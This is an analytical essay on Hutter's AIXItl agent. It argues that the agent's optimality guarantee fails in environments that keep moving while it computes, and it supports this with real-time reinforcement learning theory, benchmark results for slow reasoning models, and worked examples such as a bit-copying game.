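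Someone who builds AIXItl would have good reasons to choose a small $t$. Computers and electricity cost money, and the person who asked the question would like an answer within their lifetime. The reward that AIXItl tries to maximise doesn't account for either concern. The builder could not subtract the electricity bill from the reward, because the environment program that calculates the reward has no record of how many steps the agent used.

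### Three readings of the guarantee

If the model doesn't count the agent's time, one can still read the theorem as a result about computability, about speed to within a constant factor, or about performance in an environment that keeps running while the agent computes.

Hutter gives the computability reading when he writes that, roughly speaking, if a computable solution to AI problems exists at all, then AIXItl is such a solution. Suppose someone proved that a good policy exists but could not write it down. We could then write down an AIXItl that claims at least as much on every history, knowing only upper limits for the policy's length, its time per cycle and the length of the proof that its claims are valid.

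The time limit excludes almost nothing under this reading. Hutter assumes finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, so there are finitely many histories. A policy that answers on all of them has a slowest answer, and $t$ can be the number of steps that answer takes. The length limit is more restrictive. A table listing the best action for every history would be a computable policy, and probably a fast one. But Hutter has in mind roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations of an action and a percept per cycle, so the table would not fit within any realistic $l$.

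The theorem supports the computability reading, provided that "solution" means a policy with high, provable claims. The environment's waiting doesn't matter here, because a computable answer is computable however long it takes. In their later work on AIXI, Leike and Hutter apply a similar standard, that any ideal of a perfect agent should have an anytime algorithm, which is their name for the ever-improving approximation described earlier. This standard also has no deadline for reaching the right answer.

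The reading in terms of speed comes from another of Hutter's remarks. He writes that if a machine that outperforms human intelligence exists, AIXItl will do so too, "within the same time frame up to an (unfortunately very large) constant factor". The factor is $2^l$, which is constant because it stays the same from cycle to cycle and does not depend on $t$. But it doubles with each extra bit of length we allow the candidates, so a more complicated solution requires a larger factor.

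Computer scientists often ignore constant factors because a faster machine can make up for them. With $l$ = 100, the machine would have to be about 10³⁰ times faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that speedup would take about 200 years. The candidate policy could use the new machine too, so it would still be about 10³⁰ times faster than AIXItl.

The factor does not include the preparation before the first cycle. With the earlier figures for the three bounds and a lifetime of 2³² cycles, AIXItl would use about 10²⁹¹ times as many steps as a candidate rather than 10³⁰ times, nearly all of them before its first action. The remark about the "same time frame" is therefore accurate only if counting starts after the preparation, or if the agent lives vastly longer than Hutter imagines.

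Hutter compares the factor $2^l$ with the one in Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search is for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two numbers with a given product. It runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time and checks each proposed answer. Hutter notes that researchers have used it successfully on various problems despite its large factor, and thinks AIXItl might also work in toy environments.

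But the two methods treat quick programs differently. In Levin search, the first correct answer ends the search, so a quick program has an advantage. AIXItl can't check a move before playing it, so it keeps an early answer on an auxiliary tape until all the other policies have finished or run out of time. *From Grind to Grasp* calls success that takes a lot of work "grind", and AIXItl is an extreme case of it. The theorem supports the second reading only by limiting how much grinding AIXItl does per cycle, which does not make AIXItl fast.

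The model does not support the most ambitious reading of the dominance claim, that AIXItl would do at least as well as every policy within its bounds in a world that has its own clock. Hutter invites this reading when he lists car driving, along with poker and auctions, among the environments in which AIXI should behave optimally, but in the model the car and the traffic stand still between a percept and the agent's next action. In his later introduction, Hutter says that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess perfectly but not to drive a car or survive in nature. He says this is because the latter problems are hard to define, and does not mention that a car keeps moving while its driver thinks.

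The theorem does not support this reading. One part of it concerns claims, and the other concerns the number of steps AIXItl uses. A valid claim is a lower bound on reward in an environment that waits, and no assumption in the theorem connects the number of steps to the reward. Extending the theorem to a moving world would require the added assumption that a late action is worth as much as a prompt one, which may be true of some moving worlds and false of others.

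### When the world really does wait

In some tasks the environment does wait for the agent, and slowness doesn't weaken the guarantee. The simplest example is chess without a clock against a program that does nothing until it receives a move. The case is less clear with a human opponent. In the earlier table, AIXItl needed 35 years per move with $l$ = 40, and in that time the opponent would age and could die, even though the position on the board stayed the same.

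Theorem proving also fits well. The agent's action is an attempted proof, the percept is a proof checker's verdict, and the reward is 1 if the proof is correct. The statement does not become false while the agent computes. *From Grind to Grasp* mentions that OpenAI recently reported a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The proof would have been just as valid if they had needed 88 years, though other people might have found one first.

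In a prediction task, the environment waits for the agent if the data already exist. In Hutter's version, the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. If the sequence is an archive of old weather records, the agent can take as long as it likes over each guess. Forecasting tomorrow's weather has the same mathematical form, but the forecast is useless if it arrives next week. Because the formula is the same, one has to know where the data come from to tell the two cases apart.

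Hutter comes close to this distinction when he discusses function minimisation, which means finding an input that minimises a given function. His examples include designing a car that is cheap to produce, finding a molecule that tastes like strawberries, and choosing a painting that a particular person will like. The only way to learn how much the person likes a painting is to show it to them. Evaluations are scarce and each takes one cycle, so it makes sense to count cycles and ignore the agent's computing time.

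In other cases the function is known and quick to evaluate. Hutter says the total time needed to think of new candidates and evaluate them is then what matters. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a number of towns. An agent that knows the distances can search all the routes internally and give the perfect answer in the first cycle, however long the search takes. For 20 towns there are about 6·10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checks a billion per second needs almost two years. For 25 towns it needs about 10 million years.

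Hutter calls such a solution unacceptable from a performance perspective and postpones the problem of total time until he has introduced AIXItl, but AIXItl doesn't solve it. Because the towns wait while AIXItl computes, it will claim at least as much as any provably valid route-finding program within its bounds. But a salesman who wants a good route by tomorrow morning would do better to use the route-finding program directly, since it is $2^l$ times faster.

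Decoding an RSA message, the earlier example of a task that needs few cycles but very many steps, is similar. Hutter adds that AIXItl could in theory find the two prime factors of the public number during its preparation, which would make decoding easy, but he says that no practical preparation time would be enough. This could happen if one of the candidate programs already contained one of the factors. The program could then check the factor by dividing the public number by it. For a public number of 2,048 bits, the smaller factor can have about 1,024 bits, so $l$ would have to be larger than that, and AIXItl would have to deal with more than 10³⁰⁸ programs.

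The encrypted text does not change while AIXItl works on it, so in this sense the environment waits. But the message may lose its value in the meantime. If it contains the time of tomorrow's meeting, it will be of little use to anyone by the time AIXItl can read it. Hutter's separation of cycles from computing time does not account for this loss.

The separation fails most clearly for robots. Hutter observes that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, after which it earns no more reward. It has too little time to learn that it must recharge. In his model, this deadline can only be a number of cycles. If the battery lasts for 1,000 actions, for example, the robot has to find the charger within 1,000 actions, but it could compute for a year before each one without using any charge. A real battery loses charge while the robot stands still, and computing uses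 additional power.

Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, like the reflexes and innate behaviour of animals, or a protected childhood in which to learn, because it would otherwise have too little experience before its battery runs out. Reflexes are useful to animals in good part because they are fast, but in his model the environment waits for the agent, so a reflex that took a year would be just as useful.

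## How is an environment that keeps moving described, and how much does the difference matter?

A moving environment advances one tick at fixed intervals and applies a default action if the agent has not supplied one. The time an agent spends thinking therefore affects its reward, sometimes decisively. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a language model on road-crossing games that waited for its moves, then tested it with a running clock. Although the model never stepped in front of a car through faulty reasoning, it won only 49% of its games when the clock was slow and none when the clock was fast.

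### Ticks and default actions

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state, such as the positions of all the cars on a road, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. Hutter's environments are more general because they may respond to the whole history, but they fit this model if the state includes the history.

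Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, keep $P$ and $r$ as they are and change only how actions reach the environment. Time runs in ticks $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, which they call frames. At each tick the environment applies

$$
a_t \;=\;
\begin{cases}
\text{the agent's action} & \text{if the agent has submitted one by tick } t,\\[2pt]
\text{the default action} & \text{otherwise,}
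\end{cases}
$$

and then moves to a new state with the probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent still tries to maximise its expected total reward, but rewards now arrive once per tick rather than once per cycle. If an agent needs $D$ ticks for each decision and submits nothing in between, the environment applies the default action at $D-1$ of every $D$ ticks.

The default action can be something other than "do nothing". *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents games for language models in which a snake keeps moving in the same direction when its player hasn't answered, while a cook stands idle. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) allows a default policy that reacts to the state. The choice of default matters a great deal, because holding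 the last setting for an hour may do no harm with a heater but will with a car's steering.

Wen and colleagues print the program loops for the waiting and moving cases, which differ in only two lines. In the waiting loop, the program calls the agent and waits for it to finish. In the moving loop, the call has a time limit, and if no action has arrived by then, the program uses the default. Schneider and colleagues point out that the moving loop turns into the waiting loop when the interval between ticks is long enough, which here means longer than the agent's slowest decision. For the AIXItl in the earlier chess table with $l$ = 40, each tick would have to last about 35 years.

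Speed chess lies between the two cases. The board stays the same until the player moves, but the player's clock keeps running. Muppidi and colleagues include such games in the same framework by treating the clock as the only part of the environment that moves.

### Why the agent is no longer a function

In a waiting environment, an agent's choice of action on each history describes the agent completely. The earlier policies Quick and Slow had the same value because they made the same choices, although Quick took a thousand steps per cycle and Slow took a billion.

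In a moving environment, that description leaves out how long the agent takes to answer, which affects the reward. Suppose the agent's machine performs a million steps per tick. Quick then answers at every tick, while Slow answers at one tick in a thousand and the environment applies the default action at the other 999. On a machine a thousand times faster, Slow would also answer at every tick. A policy's value therefore depends on the machine that runs it and on the length of a tick.

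Muppidi and colleagues conclude that the agent is a procedure that runs in time, rather than a function from states to actions. Many procedures can compute the same function but earn different rewards. Each of Slow's answers also arrives a thousand ticks after the situation it responds to, which Schneider and colleagues call the stale state problem.

### The action in flight

In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) formalize this kind of interaction for learning agents. The agent has exactly one tick to choose an action. While it chooses $\hat a_t$, the environment moves from state $s_t$ under $a_t$, the action the agent chose one tick before.

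The state $s_t$ alone is then not enough to predict what happens next, because the next state also depends on the action already in flight. Ramstedt and Pal therefore make that action part of the state, which becomes the pair $(s_t, a_t)$. For a finite set of actions, the probabilities for the next pair are

$$
P_{\mathrm{RT}}\bigl(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \,\big|\, s_t, a_t, \hat a_t\bigr) \;=\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,a_{t+1} = \hat a_t\,],
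$$

where the last factor is 1 if the two actions are equal and 0 if they are not. The first factor moves the world with the old action, and the second puts the new choice in its place. The reward at tick $t$ is $r(s_t, a_t)$, so the new choice cannot affect the reward until the next tick.

Ramstedt and Pal prove two theorems about translating between real-time and turn-based interaction. Let $E$ be an environment, and let $E^{+}$ be the same environment with the action in flight added to its state. Their first theorem is that, for every policy π that sees both parts of the state,

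$$
\text{real-time}(E, \pi) \;=\; \text{turn-based}(E^{+}, \pi).
$$

Both sides stand for the whole random process of states and rewards. A policy that has one tick to act in $E$ therefore faces the same process as it would in $E^{+}$, which waits for it to act. Every result about waiting environments applies to $E^{+}$.

The second theorem is the converse and covers games such as chess and Go. Ramstedt and Pal add a bit to the state that records whose turn it is. The bit flips at every tick, and the game advances only at every other tick, so the agent can choose while the game stands still. Real-time interaction with this extended environment contains the original turn-based process, spread over twice as many ticks. But the game pauses for exactly one tick per turn, whereas Hutter's environments wait until the agent acts, however long that takes.

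Ramstedt and Pal acknowledge that $E^{+}$ is mathematically the same as an older model in which actions take one tick to travel from the agent to the environment. They give it a new name because the delay has a different cause, namely the time the agent needs to choose.

The first theorem also doesn't imply that $E^{+}$ is as easy to learn as $E$. Ramstedt and Pal ran Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, in both versions of several simulated control tasks, and it did worse in the real-time version. They suspect this is because the algorithm had to learn from experience how a choice passes through the extra part of the state. They therefore designed an algorithm with this knowledge built in, and it outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both kinds of interaction.

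### A lamp and two buttons

A small example shows how much reward the agent loses because of the delay. Suppose a lamp is either red or green at each tick, and the agent has a red and a green button. The agent earns 1 whenever it presses the button that matches the lamp at that tick. The lamp keeps its colour from one tick to the next with probability 0.9. If the lamp waits for the agent, the agent can look at it, press the matching button and earn 1 every time.

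Now suppose the agent takes one tick to choose. The lamp is red, and the agent's previous choice, green, takes effect at this tick, so the reward is 0 whatever the agent does now. If it chooses red, the next pair is (red, red) with probability 0.9 and (green, red) with probability 0.1, so its expected reward at the next tick is 0.9. An agent that always chooses the colour it sees earns 0.9 per tick on average, and no policy can do better.

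If each choice takes effect $D$ ticks later, the colour the agent saw is still the right one with probability $(1 + 0.8^{D})/2$. This is 0.82 for two ticks, 0.66 for five and 0.55 for ten, which is little better than guessing.

The result is different if the lamp changes colour at every tick. An agent with a delay of one tick always earns 1 by pressing the opposite of the colour it sees. With a delay of two ticks, it presses the colour it sees. Even a long delay does no harm here if the agent knows its length.

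### Which delays can one rewrite as waiting?

A fixed, known delay of more than one tick also has a waiting equivalent. If the agent can begin a new decision at every tick, the state has to include all the pending actions rather than just one. If the agent finishes each decision before it begins the next, one can instead group $D$ ticks into a single cycle. The new environment takes the agent's action, runs the $D$ ticks with the default action where necessary, returns the result, and then waits. The agent may receive less reward in this environment than it would without the delay, but Hutter's theory covers environments of this kind.

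This method fails if the delay depends on the agent's own computation. Suppose two programs face the lamp that always changes, and both press the opposite colour to the one they see. The program that takes one tick to decide is right every time, while the one that takes two ticks is wrong every time one of its own choices takes effect. But the two would earn the same reward in any waiting environment, because they choose the same action on every history, so no waiting environment can represent this lamp for both programs.

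One could build a waiting environment for a single program by putting a copy of the program inside it and counting the copy's steps. This environment would give the wrong rewards to any program that runs faster or slower, so it would be useless for comparing agents.

Muppidi and colleagues get around the problem by having the agent choose its delay in advance, as a number of ticks $k$. A planner then computes for exactly that long while a much faster reflex policy supplies the actions. Because the agent chooses the delay, the rules for the environment can include it. The result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps can last for different lengths of time. They note that adding actions in flight to the state, as Ramstedt and Pal do, would be awkward here, because the state would have to grow with the number of possible delays and record how far each computation had got.

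Their solution works only if the planner finishes on time and choosing $k$ takes almost no time. If choosing $k$ took longer, the agent would also have to decide how long to spend choosing it. An agent whose delay is a by-product of its computation does not meet these conditions.

### Three ways to lose reward

Nobody has run AIXItl at a useful size, so the experiments that follow instead measure how much thinking time hurts other agents' performance.

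Riemer and colleagues compare a real-time agent with an ideal one that takes the best action at every tick. They call the difference in reward regret and prove that it has three parts:

$$
\Delta_{\text{real-time}} \;=\; \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}} .
$$

The learning term is the reward the agent loses while it learns how the environment works, which it would lose even if the environment waited. The inaction term comes from ticks at which the environment applies the default action, and the delay term comes from actions that respond to an old state. Suppose the agent acts once every $I$ ticks, each decision takes $D$ ticks, and $T$ ticks pass in total. In the worst case, where the default action is always bad, the three terms have the following orders of magnitude.

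| Source of loss | Loss over $T$ ticks |
|---|---|
| Learning | at least $\sqrt{T/I}$ |
| Inaction | $T \cdot (I-1)/I$ |
| Delay | at least $(T/I)\cdot(1 - p^{D})$ |

Here $p$ measures the environment's predictability as the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If the environment is deterministic, $p$ is 1 and delay does no harm, as with the lamp that always changes.

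An agent that makes one decision after another and needs more than one tick for each loses reward through inaction at a constant rate, no matter how much its decisions improve with learning. Its total loss from inaction therefore grows in proportion to time.

Both losses appear in the example of the lamp that keeps its colour with probability 0.9. Suppose the agent takes five ticks per decision and the default is to press nothing. The agent presses a button on one tick in five, and 66% of those presses are right, so it earns about 0.13 per tick instead of 1. Of the 0.87 lost per tick, inaction accounts for 0.80 and delay for 0.07.

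Riemer and colleagues remove the inaction by using extra processors to run several copies of the agent that start at different ticks. With five copies, the agent in the example could press a button at every tick and earn 0.66 per tick, but each choice would still be based on what the lamp showed five ticks earlier.

The researchers tested this with neural networks of 1 million to 1 billion parameters, which learned to play Game Boy and Atari games at about 60 frames per second. A larger network takes longer to choose an action. In Tetris, networks of 1 million parameters or more could not beat random play when they made one decision at a time. With staggered copies, even the largest network earned reward at a much higher rate. The number of copies needed to avoid inaction grew roughly in line with the time per decision.

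The remaining effect of delay varied from game to game. In Krull, which is fairly predictable, large networks could outperform humans despite a considerable delay. In Boxing, the opponent behaves very randomly, and the larger networks had great difficulty staying at human level. This fits the formula, in which delay matters only to the extent that the environment is unpredictable. Riemer and colleagues leave out agents whose computing time depends on the situation, so their bounds do not show when an agent should think for longer.

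### How long to search

Muppidi and colleagues study that question with a planner in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The planner uses a neural network to identify promising moves and a tree search to simulate what could follow from them. More simulations give better moves but take longer.

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the world keeps moving during the search. The planner performs 32 simulations per tick and can search for one to four ticks. Until the search ends, the neural network chooses a move at each tick without searching. The planner includes these moves in its simulations, so it plans for the position in which its own move will be played. Every option uses the same average number of simulations per tick, so differences in score come from when the agent searches, not how much it computes.

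In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change while the player thinks, but each simulation uses one unit of the player's clock. A player who runs out of time must play the network's immediate moves from then on.

The researchers compared fixed search budgets with a small additional network, called a gate, that sets the search time based on the position. Each score is an average over 100 episodes, and in the two board games also over five clock settings.

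| Game | Available budgets (simulations) | Best fixed budget | Score with that budget | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 32, 64, 96, 128 | 96 | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 32, 64, 96, 128 | 96 | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 32, 64, 96, 128 | 32 | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 2, 8, 32, 128 | 128 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 16, 32, 64, 96 | 64 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In four of the five games, the largest fixed budget was not the best, and in Snake the smallest was best. Go is the clearest example of better moves not leading to better results. In a separate tournament between search budgets, a player with 96 simulations per move scored 0.595 against one with 64 (0.5 is an even match), but 64 was the better fixed budget when the clock was limited.

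Speed Hex is the exception, but the result depends on the penalty for running out of time. In another version, where a player lost immediately if its clock ran out, the player with the deepest search became much easier to beat. The gate scored 0.89 on average against that player, which always used 128 simulations, and 0.69 against one that always used 32.

The gate beat every fixed budget in all five games because the best search time changes with the position. In Pac-Man it reacted at once when a ghost was close and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it reacted at once on nearly empty boards and searched longer on crowded ones. No simple rule about difficult positions would work for both games, because the gate searched less in dangerous Pac-Man positions and more in dangerous Tetris ones.

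In training, the researchers paused the simulation for each search and then advanced the game by the right number of ticks. To check that this reflects real time, they ran Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining the gate. They tried three types of processor and five speeds, from 8 to 12 frames per second. At 9 frames per second, scores in all three games stayed close to those in the simulation.

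Problems appeared when the planner could no longer keep up. In Tetris on the slowest processor, an A40, it missed 0.05% of its deadlines at 8 frames per second and 51% at 12. On the fastest, an H100, it missed 0.014% at every speed. The program and its possible delays were the same on both processors.

The planner had a perfect simulator of each game, and the researchers chose the list of search budgets by hand. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have neither advantage.

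### Language models against the clock

Many current language models reason at length before they answer. Wen and colleagues tested how much this hurts their performance in three games: crossing a road, steering a snake, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments a model generates one after another, and advanced the game after a fixed number of them.

The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which finishes its reasoning, however long that takes, and then plans several moves ahead. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. A third agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once and gives the fast one access to the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The table gives each agent's average score over the three games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

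| Tokens per tick | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent scores far higher than the other agent when the game moves slowly and far lower when it moves fast, although neither agent has changed. Since R1 and V3 are different models, Wen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on harder versions of the games with its reasoning switched on and off. Its average score with reasoning fell from 0.81 to below 0.01 as the games sped up, while its score without reasoning stayed at 0.42.

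These games are not fast by human standards. Wen and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated corresponds closely to real time, and they repeated the test with one tick every six minutes, or about 8,000 tokens. The planning agent scored 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in the snake game and 0 in the kitchen game. In one case, the snake crashed into a wall because the agent was following a plan made for an earlier position.

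Schneider and colleagues distinguish two ways such an agent can fail. A logic error is a wrong action, such as stepping in front of a visible car, and a real-time error is a failure to act in time. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three ways and tested them on a road-crossing task that was not part of any copy's training.

| Training | Games won at 400 tokens per tick | Games won at 50 | Main error at 50 |
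|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49.2% | 0% | Failure to act (100% of games) |
| Reasoning always cut off in time | 97.2% | 24.2% | Wrong action (75.8%) |
| Clock speeds up during training | 94.6% | 69.3% | Failure to act (19.0%) |

The model from the waiting game made no logic errors at either speed. At 50 tokens per tick, this is weak evidence about its reasoning, because a car always hit it before it could make a mistake. The evidence is stronger at 400 tokens, where the model won about half its games and lost the rest only because it acted too late. Cutting its reasoning short made the model act on time but often wrongly.

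The third model also received each new state while it was still reasoning, so it could revise its decision before acting. It learned to divide its time much better, but the test covers one small model and simple grid games.

Other researchers have tested the same models both with the environment paused and with it running. In *StarCraft*, a strategy game, *Orak* (2025) reports that all three models tested had perfect scores at the easy level when the game paused for them. When it kept running, only GPT-4o kept its perfect score. GPT-4o averaged 27 seconds per step, compared with 20 for GPT-4o-mini and 99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the fastest model did not score highest. At the hard level, all three scored zero in real time.

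Pausing doesn't solve every problem that a moving world creates. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), which tests agents that work from images and text, reports that GPT-6 Luna solved only 29.8% of the real-time tasks even when they paused for it. Pausing also raised Luna's success rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on tasks that required reasoning about changes over time but no quick action. On tasks with neither requirement, the rate rose from 45.2% to 52.7%, which could easily be chance. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in understanding a changing scene, apart from responding to it in time.

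An agent's score in a game that pauses while it responds may not predict how well it will do in one that keeps running. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) makes this point about GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds per response. Sol beat a faster model called Jev in five of six types of game when the games paused, but pausing removed Sol's one disadvantage, its slowness.

How researchers measure time also affects the comparison. A test in real seconds includes the speed of the servers running the model, as *Realtime-Bench* (2026) notes, so the same model could score differently on another machine. Counting tokens avoids this but ignores real differences in speed between models, so seconds are the better measure for an agent that has to cross a road.

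Office tasks can have deadlines too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps, and time in the simulation passes while the model generates its answer. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score of the models tested, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

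A slow agent can still win if its decisions are good enough. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a test in which the game pauses while a model decides, then runs for as long as the decision took before the action takes effect. GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds per decision, and the other models needed 4 to 7. Yet GPT-5.5 had the highest average win rate, 0.60, while GPT-5.4 had the lowest, 0.07.

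## Does AIXItl still match faster policies when the environment keeps moving?

In general it does not. The theorem still holds in a moving environment, but it compares AIXItl with policies that act as rarely as AIXItl does, and a policy that runs alone can act much more often. In the example below, a program that copies one bit earns about 2,000 times as much reward when it runs alone as AIXItl does with that program among its candidates.

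### Two paces

Let μ be a moving environment. Grouping D ticks of μ into one cycle gives a waiting environment, μ(D), where μ receives the default action at the first D − 1 ticks and the agent's choice at the last. If AIXItl always uses its full allowance of steps before it answers, its delay is fixed, so a single μ(D) describes its situation.

The argument that follows comes directly from these definitions, not from a published theorem. Write $R(p, D)$ for the average reward that policy $p$ would earn over some long period if its actions reached μ once every D ticks. Running alone, $p$ needs $D_p$ ticks per decision. AIXItl, written $A$ here, needs $D_A$. The theorem puts both at the same interface, so it is about $R(A, D_A)$ and $R(p, D_A)$. Someone who has to choose between AIXItl and $p$ wants to compare $R(A, D_A)$ with $R(p, D_p)$. The difference between those two has two parts:

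$$
R(p,D_p) - R(A,D_A) \;=\; \underbrace{R(p,D_p) - R(p,D_A)}_{\text{cost of slowing } p \text{ down}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(p,D_A) - R(A,D_A)}_{\text{difference at the same pace}} .
$$

The theorem helps only with the difference at the same pace, and even there it needs further assumptions, because it concerns the values that policies claim rather than the reward they earn. In the best case, the environment is known and every candidate claims its exact value. AIXItl then earns at least as much as $p$ at the same pace, so this difference is at most 0.

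In a waiting environment, μ(D) is the same for every D, so slowing $p$ down does not hurt its performance and the two comparisons give the same answer. In a moving environment, slowing $p$ down can hurt its performance a lot, and no assumption in the theorem limits how much. It can also have no effect or even help, so the theorem does not determine whether AIXItl does worse than $p$ running at its original speed.

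Counting every tick as a cycle would not avoid the problem. AIXItl would then have to answer at every tick, but it has no answer until all its candidates have finished, so it would miss most of its cycles. The theorem would not apply to it, because the theorem describes an agent that completes the whole procedure in every cycle.

### Copying a bit

Suppose a screen shows a new random bit at each tick, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent earns 1 if it outputs that bit at the next tick, and nothing if it outputs the other bit or stays silent, which is its default action. A reflex policy that copies each bit within one tick earns 1 per tick after the first.

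Now let AIXItl play with $l$ = 10 bits and with $t$ equal to the number of steps its machine performs in one tick. Assume a programming language in which the copying program fits into ten bits, and a bound $l_P$ that leaves room for the proof about its claims. AIXItl has about 1,024 programs to run for up to one tick each, so it needs about 1,024 ticks per action. It sees a bit, computes for 1,024 ticks, and outputs its answer when the screen has long moved on. The bit it should output by then is independent of the one it saw, so it is right half the time. For an agent with a delay of D ticks that answers with a bit, the average reward per tick is

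$$
r(D) \;=\;
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } D = 1,\\[2pt]
\dfrac{1}{2D} & \text{if } D \ge 2 .
\end{cases}
$$

With D = 1,024 this is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005.

| | Ticks per cycle | Reward per cycle | Reward per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying program, running alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying program at AIXItl's pace | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| AIXItl | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

If a tick lasts a tenth of a second, the copying program earns 36,000 in an hour and AIXItl earns about 18.

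None of this contradicts the theorem. Suppose 100 of AIXItl's cycles remain. Any policy that outputs a bit in each cycle will earn 50 on average, so 50 is the highest valid claim. The copying program and AIXItl both claim 50, which satisfies the theorem because it requires only that AIXItl's claim be at least as high. Those 100 cycles last 102,400 ticks, in which the copying program would earn 102,400 if it ran alone. It cannot claim that number, because a valid claim may not exceed the reward available at AIXItl's pace, so the program's biggest advantage, its speed, does not affect the vote.

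The loss comes from the delay, not from a bad choice among the candidates. If AIXItl happens to run the copying program first, the right answer is on its auxiliary tape after one tick, in time to earn the reward. But AIXItl then spends another 1,023 ticks on the other programs before it answers. Information about its own delay would not help AIXItl, since no one can predict the bits.

A much shorter delay would do almost as much damage. In the bit game, an agent that needs two ticks instead of one earns 1/4 per tick, because it answers half as often and any late answer is a guess, right half the time. Muppidi and colleagues argue more generally that a perfect action can be far worse than an adequate one if it comes a moment too late.

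### What the default action contributes

AIXItl's low score depends on the rule that it outputs nothing while it computes. If the environment instead repeats AIXItl's last answer until the next one arrives, every tick has an output bit. Each bit has an even chance of being right, so AIXItl earns an average of 0.5 per tick, about a thousand times as much as before.

This improvement comes from the new rule, under which the environment rewards guesses at 1,024 ticks per cycle instead of one. AIXItl's computation contributes nothing to it, since a policy that always outputs 0 would also earn 0.5 per tick.

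The default could also be a good policy. Suppose the machine that connects AIXItl to the screen copies each bit whenever AIXItl has no answer ready. AIXItl then earns a reward of 1 at each of the first 1,023 ticks of a cycle and 0.5 on average at the last tick, when its stale answer replaces the copy.

| Default action | Copying program alone | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Repeat the last answer | 1 | 0.5 |
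| Copy the latest bit | 1 | 0.9995 |

With the copying default, AIXItl would earn more reward if it were slower, because it would interfere less often. Its reward is nearly as high as the copying program's, but this is due to the default. A claim that AIXItl matches faster policies in some moving environment therefore means little unless it also specifies what happens at the ticks AIXItl misses.

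The ratios in the table also depend on where zero is on the reward scale. Suppose a wrong bit is worse than silence, so that a correct bit earns 2, silence 1 and a wrong bit 0. AIXItl then averages 1 per tick whether the default is silence or repetition, which is half of what the copying program earns. But an agent that never answered would also get 1 per tick from the silent default, so AIXItl's computation again adds nothing.

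### Policies that fit into one tick

AIXItl avoids these losses if it finishes all its computation within a single tick. Every candidate that takes a full tick or less then has the same delay alone as it has inside AIXItl, so slowing it down costs nothing. The condition is

$$
2^{l} \cdot t \;\le\; S ,
$$

where $S$ is the number of steps the machine performs per tick. For a machine with a billion steps per second and ticks of a tenth of a second, $S$ is 100 million. Taking the theorem's orders of magnitude as exact, AIXItl can then give each candidate the following number of steps.

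| Length limit $l$ | Candidate programs | Largest possible $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 97,656 steps |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 95 steps |
| 26 bits | about 67 million | 1 step |
| 27 bits | about 134 million | less than 1 step |

In logarithms, the condition on the length limit $l$ and the time limit $t$ is $l + \log_2 t \le 26.6$, so each bit added to the length limit halves the largest time limit allowed. At a length limit of 26 bits, a little more than three typed characters, a program has only one step and can't do much.

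A policy that runs alone can use all 100 million steps of the tick and be as long as the machine's memory allows. With $l$ = 10, AIXItl covers only policies that are at most ten bits long and use no more than about 0.1 percent of those steps. Katayama considers a time limit natural in the real world, where each interaction has to finish in a limited time. But that deadline applies to the whole agent, whereas AIXItl's limit applies to each candidate separately.

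Slowing the environment or speeding up the machine helps surprisingly little. A heating system that needs one decision an hour gives AIXItl 3.6 trillion steps per tick. With $l$ = 20, each candidate gets about 3.4 million steps, which is enough for a real calculation, but 20 bits can hardly describe such a calculation. With one decision a year, the budget in the logarithmic condition rises from 26.6 to only about 55. If the ticks stay at a tenth of a second and the machine becomes a billion times faster, candidates can be at most 56 bits long, and at that length each again gets only one step.

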